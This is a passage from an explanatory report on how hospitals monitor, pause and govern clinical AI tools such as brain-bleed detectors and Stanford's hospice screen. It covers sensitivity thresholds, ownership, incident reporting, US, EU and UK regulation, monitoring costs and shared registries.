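This share reaches 10% when *s* is about 77%. If *s* is lower, radiologists would miss more bleeds with the AI than without it. The calculation leaves out false flags and any time the AI saves, and it assumes radiologists don't become more careful as the AI gets worse. Even so, the hospital can use it to justify a particular threshold.

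General rules don't account for how much a particular AI helps. *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, an article by Censinet, which sells risk-management software, suggests that a performance drop of more than 5% from baseline often calls for retraining the AI or switching it off. For this AI, that would mean acting at a sensitivity of about 81%, when it was still preventing some missed bleeds. For an AI that barely helped to begin with, a 5% drop might be too much to allow.

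By the earlier calculation, the hospital would need about three months to detect a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75%, so staff will often have to act on weaker evidence. That is reasonable for a restriction or a pause, which they can reverse within a day. Permanently withdrawing an AI that helps patients would be a more serious mistake, so that decision requires stronger evidence.

Censinet requires evidence that the cause is fixed, a successful period in silent mode, and approval from the responsible clinician before a suspended AI is switched back on. A week in silent mode would show whether the flag rate had returned to normal, but it would include only about ten bleeds, too few to confirm sensitivity. Staff should therefore also test the repaired AI on older scans with known bleeds, including some from the affected scanner.

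### Stanford's framework and the hospice screen

At Stanford, each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do. Keyes and colleagues say they built the framework around the requirement to act when an AI fails to behave as intended, so a plan should not include measures that nobody would act on.

One of the tools that Stanford monitors this way reads hospital patients' records and flags those who might be suited to hospice care, which aims at comfort near the end of life. Shah and colleagues report both its performance and its impact. For 81% of the flags they responded to, clinicians agreed that the patient was or might become suitable for a consultation. Of the patients they confirmed, 20% were referred to inpatient hospice care, or about 16 for every 100 flags with a response.

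If agreement were low, Stanford would need to examine the model, its instructions or the records it receives. A low referral rate could have other causes that a more accurate model would not fix. Some patients may not be ready for hospice care or may not want it, and Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit.

Censinet says that clinicians can answer a flag with replies such as "Reach out to team" or "Not relevant", and that Stanford adjusts or retires the tool if too many choose "Not relevant". OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, another company's summary of the framework, says that a review after the pilot led Stanford to expand the hospice screen. It also describes a model that assesses patients' risk of peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. The model missed its targets for follow-up, so Stanford changed the workflow, and more patients got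 the tests they needed.

The right threshold depends on what a tool is for. Stanford's screen for infections after surgery deliberately flags many patients for trained reviewers so that few infections are missed. It aims for reviewers to confirm an infection in 10% of flagged patients, a rate that would be very poor for the hospice screen.

Stanford also updates each tool's test set with clinicians' responses, which keeps the set current but could introduce verification bias. If clinicians respond mostly to flagged patients, the set will fill with patients the tool has already found. The tool's measured sensitivity would then rise even if it missed as many suitable patients as before. Adding a random sample of unflagged patients would help prevent this.

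### What to settle before launch

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend that before hospitals start using an AI, they define safety thresholds, plans for pausing it and a substitute workflow. Once the AI is in use, the people who chose and paid for it have reasons to explain away a bad result, and a written threshold makes that harder.

Some evidence is also impossible to collect later. Shah and colleagues could give no performance figure for a Stanford tool that finds patients who could move to a unit for less severe illness, because Stanford launched the tool before consistently collecting clinicians' feedback.

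*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* lists what a plan should contain: thresholds, review dates, baseline performance, the data that monitoring will need, the people responsible, and criteria for returning to an earlier version or retiring the AI.

The hospital also needs someone who can switch the AI off at any hour. Censinet quotes a test of whether staff can name who could disable a decision-support tool within five minutes. It recommends letting the technical and clinical owners switch a tool off without waiting for a committee, and reviewing the decision afterwards.

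Switching off the brain-bleed AI returns the reading list to its usual order. Every radiologist has to know that the AI is off, because otherwise some may take a missing flag as a sign that a scan is clear. A ward that pauses its deterioration AI needs another way to spot patients who are getting worse, such as a score that nurses calculate from vital signs. Its staff also need to still know how to use that method.

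Hospitals may neglect to plan how they will monitor and stop an AI. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* looked back at two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and found that, when the AI went live or the pilot began, these plans were less complete than those for data protection and procurement. Two deployments are too few to represent the NHS, and nobody tested whether different assessors would have scored them alike.

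### Who owns the AI

Several people may need to investigate one warning. For the rise from 9% to 13%, a radiologist would reread the flags, an analyst would work out whether chance could explain it, and an IT specialist would check the routing. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US nonprofit, reports that some organisations make three such people jointly responsible for each AI.

When responsibility is shared, it is still unclear who decides. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to name the person accountable for final safety decisions and to reassign the role when that person leaves. They also want an internal technology owner for every AI system, including those that suppliers run, and a separate team to oversee the people who deploy it. At Stanford, senior executives sit on the AI committees instead of waiting for reports, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health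 Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). Their presence should make it easier to stop a project the hospital has invested in.

When nobody is assigned to monitor an AI, monitoring depends on individual initiative. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found through interviews that most institutions or research groups used improvised methods. One clinical informatics leader recalled that their medical centre's first rule was just to check each AI once a year, because until then "we weren't monitoring anything".

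Duke Health in North Carolina handles AI safety problems through its existing system for reporting patient safety incidents. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom works there, explain that staff can mark an ordinary incident report as involving AI. A clinician who specialises in AI review and a member of the AI governance team then join the usual investigation, along with the AI's clinical and technical owners. They record how serious the event was, its root cause and what they did about it, even if no patient was harmed. Complaints that don't concern safety, such as those about an awkward screen layout, go into a separate database.

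A root-cause analysis should cover more than the AI's answer. Suppose a patient's bleed goes unreported for six hours. The AI may have missed it because a new scanning protocol produced thicker slices, and the radiologist may have searched less carefully because the AI hadn't flagged the scan. Neither retraining the AI nor reminding the radiologist to be careful would address both problems.

Duke's method works only if someone realises that AI was involved. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients rarely know this and that clinicians' awareness varies. A hospital that logs every AI run could instead look up the patient in each serious incident and see which AI tools had processed their data.

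### What the law requires

Laws and official guidance divide these duties between manufacturers and hospitals. The United States also splits responsibility between federal agencies. Joyce and colleagues note that the FDA regulates AI that counts as a medical device, but many documentation tools fall outside its authority.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how hospitals and companies measure the performance of AI devices in real use, what leads them to investigate further, and how they respond when performance falls. Comments closed on December 1, 2025. The request was not draft guidance and proposed no new duties. The FDA has since awarded ECRI the evaluation contract mentioned earlier.

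US law requires hospitals to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer when a medical device may have caused a death, and to tell the manufacturer when one may have caused a serious injury. It also lets a manufacturer get approval for future changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". Under the FDA's guidance for AI, the plan should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects they could have. The manufacturer can then retrain the AI within the plan without a new application. A hospital could therefore receive an authorised update that nobody has tested on that hospital's patients.

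The European Union's AI Act gives hospitals more explicit duties. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses high-risk AI must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor how the AI works. If the AI may pose a risk, the organisation must suspend its use and inform the provider. The same article sets the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Article 72 requires the provider to run its own post-market monitoring. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that this monitoring cover clinicians' overrides and unapproved uses as well as errors, and that contracts state who monitors what.

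The Act, as passed in 2024, was to apply these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until August 2028, so hospitals need to confirm the date that applies to each product. They can set up monitoring before then. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, gives the example of a cancer service that tests each supplier update on its own past cases and compares the AI's predictions with patients' outcomes six months later.

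In Great Britain, regulations that took effect on June 16, 2025 require manufacturers to plan the surveillance of their devices and to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. These rules may change again, since a National Commission that the British regulator set up to advise on AI in healthcare issued its blueprint in September 2026. The regulations don't specify how a radiology department should audit its AI. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance describes methods for doing so, such as the pneumothorax audit described earlier, but like the American College of Radiology's practice parameter for AI, it is professional guidance, not law.

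### How much monitoring happens

The earlier figure, that 9% of FDA-registered AI tools have a surveillance plan, comes from a review of reporting gaps cited by Dolin and colleagues. It is based on what manufacturers report, so it doesn't measure how many hospitals monitor their AI. A manufacturer may have a plan that is missing from the public documents, or may publish a plan and not carry it out.

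Estimates of how many hospitals monitor their AI depend on what counts as monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals did some post-launch monitoring in 2024, though most of those had no continuous way to detect drift. Censinet puts the share of healthcare organisations with structured monitoring below 15%. Both figures could be right if many hospitals check their AI only occasionally. For imaging, the Stanford HAI policy brief on monitoring brain-bleed AI says most deployed systems lack robust performance monitoring.

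Clinicians' role in monitoring may be especially neglected. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but no study reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch. Yesil's conclusion that such oversight was "entirely absent" goes further than the evidence. The studies may have left out oversight that existed, or may have ended before it began, and 12 studies can't show what most hospitals do.

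The pattern is still plausible, because a hospital must approve an AI before using it but can put off monitoring it indefinitely. Joyce and colleagues describe Bryan Health, a US health system with five expert groups that can each assess a proposed AI with 12 questions. Bryan Health was still defining its criteria for monitoring AI after launch.

### Cost, small hospitals and shared registries

Expert time is a large part of the cost. In the running example, reviewing every disagreement and 2,000 unflagged scans takes about 127 hours a year. A hospital that did the same for 20 AI products would need about 2,540 hours, which is more than one full-time expert works in a year. It would also have to pay for software, analysts and the time spent investigating warnings.

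Censinet recommends spending 10% to 15% of the AI budget on monitoring and cybersecurity, but the company sells products for that purpose. Joyce and colleagues would instead match the effort to the risk. A low-risk tool might need only a feedback button and an occasional review, leaving more expert time for an AI that could miss a brain bleed.

Large hospitals can spread the work of monitoring over more patients. Stanford estimates that its hospice screen saves about 6,570 hours of staff time a year, so even several hundred hours of monitoring would leave most of that saving. A small hospital would save less time with the same tool but might need almost as many hours to monitor it, because an audit's precision depends mainly on how many cases reviewers check, not on the hospital's size.

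Suppose a small hospital does 1,000 head scans a year, and 50 of the patients have a bleed. An expert takes 50 hours to reread every scan and finds that the AI flagged 42 of the 50 bleeds. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's sensitivity is then 71% to 93%, so even after checking every scan, the hospital doesn't know whether sensitivity is above the 77% threshold. It would need more than two years to collect the about 120 confirmed bleeds needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75%.

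If twenty such hospitals pooled their results, they would have 1,000 bleeds a year. They could measure an average sensitivity of 85% to within about two percentage points. If a supplier's update lowered it to 75% at every hospital, they could detect the fall in about six weeks.

The American College of Radiology runs a registry of this kind, called Assess-AI. Joyce and colleagues explain that participating organisations automatically send it results from certain types of AI. The College reports back to each organisation and looks for trends that would not be visible at a single site.

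A registry can also help find the cause of a fault. Suppose sensitivity falls at the 12 hospitals that have installed a new version of the AI but not at the eight that still use the old one. The update is then the likely cause, and the supplier has to fix it. If sensitivity falls at only one hospital, staff there should look first at their scanners, patients and settings. The comparison requires each hospital to report which version of the AI it uses and to define a bleed in the same way. If they all judge the AI against the radiologist's report, pooling more cases will make the estimate of sensitivity more precise but won't remove the bias that arises when radiologists go along with the AI.

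Hospitals also depend on suppliers for information they can't collect themselves. Joyce and colleagues want contracts to require suppliers to tell hospitals about any update that might affect safety and to help investigate problems. A small hospital may have little power to demand this alone, but it could negotiate jointly with others that use the same product.

Some hospitals may hesitate to share their failures because a record of a missed diagnosis could be used against them in court. Joyce and colleagues suggest legal protection for hospitals that share safety information, along with technical support for those with fewer resources. They expect that without that support, the divide will grow between communities whose hospitals can use AI safely and those whose hospitals can't.
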